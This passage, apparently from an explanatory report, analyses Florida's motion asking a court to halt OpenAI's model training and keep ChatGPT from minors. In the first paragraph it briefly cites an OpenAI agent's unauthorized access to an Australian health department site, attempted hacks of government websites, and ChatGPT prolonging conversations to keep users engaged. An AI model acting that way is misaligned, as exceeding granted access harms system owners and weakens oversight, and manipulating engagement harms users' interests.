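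The September motion justifies a halt by citing the summer's Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site, as Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. It also uses Altman's support for a slowdown against him, claiming that OpenAI and its peers "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The other requests concern users. Uthmeier wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop presenting it as safe or human, and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people talking.

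Uthmeier already had a court, a defendant and a set of legal claims from the lawsuit about users, and the runaway agents were his reason for asking for a halt. The case is the best example so far for the argument that child-protection rules can lead to broader oversight, because it let a state without a frontier AI law ask a judge to decide whether OpenAI may build new models.

However, the complaint only loosely supports a halt to training. It concerns a product that Floridians use, and a model still in training has not misled any customer. A judge could order OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and still refuse to halt training. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In late October, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times,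 still described the injunction only as a request.
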